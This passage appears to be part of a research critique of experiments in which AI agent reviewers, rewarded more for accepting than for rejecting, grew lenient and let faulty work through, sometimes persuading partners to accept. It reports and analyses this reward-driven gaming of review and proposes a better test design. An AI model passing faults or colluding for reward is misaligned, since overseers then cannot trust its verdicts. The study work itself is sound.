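These experiments don't separate accuracy from leniency. In the game, an agent that accepts everything is right 87% of the time, while one that follows the rule is right 13% of the time. As the agents grew more lenient, more of their verdicts were correct, but they also let more faults through.

The experiments also don't show how much difference sharing the reward made. An agent's own verdict earns it 8.7 points for accepting and 1.3 for rejecting, whether or not its partner receives the same points. Sharing gives the agent another reason to persuade its partner to accept, but neither Luo and colleagues nor Cahyono compared shared rewards with separate ones.

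They also didn't test rival rewards, which might produce the opposite bias, since people competing for a prize marked down their rivals' work. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) concludes that reviewers become competitors when review scores decide who gets access, but it concerns academic peer review, so it is weak evidence about how AI agents would behave. A direct test would give agents a known mixture of sound and faulty work, let them see the evidence, and change only whose success they gain from. It would also count the faults they miss separately from the sound work they reject.
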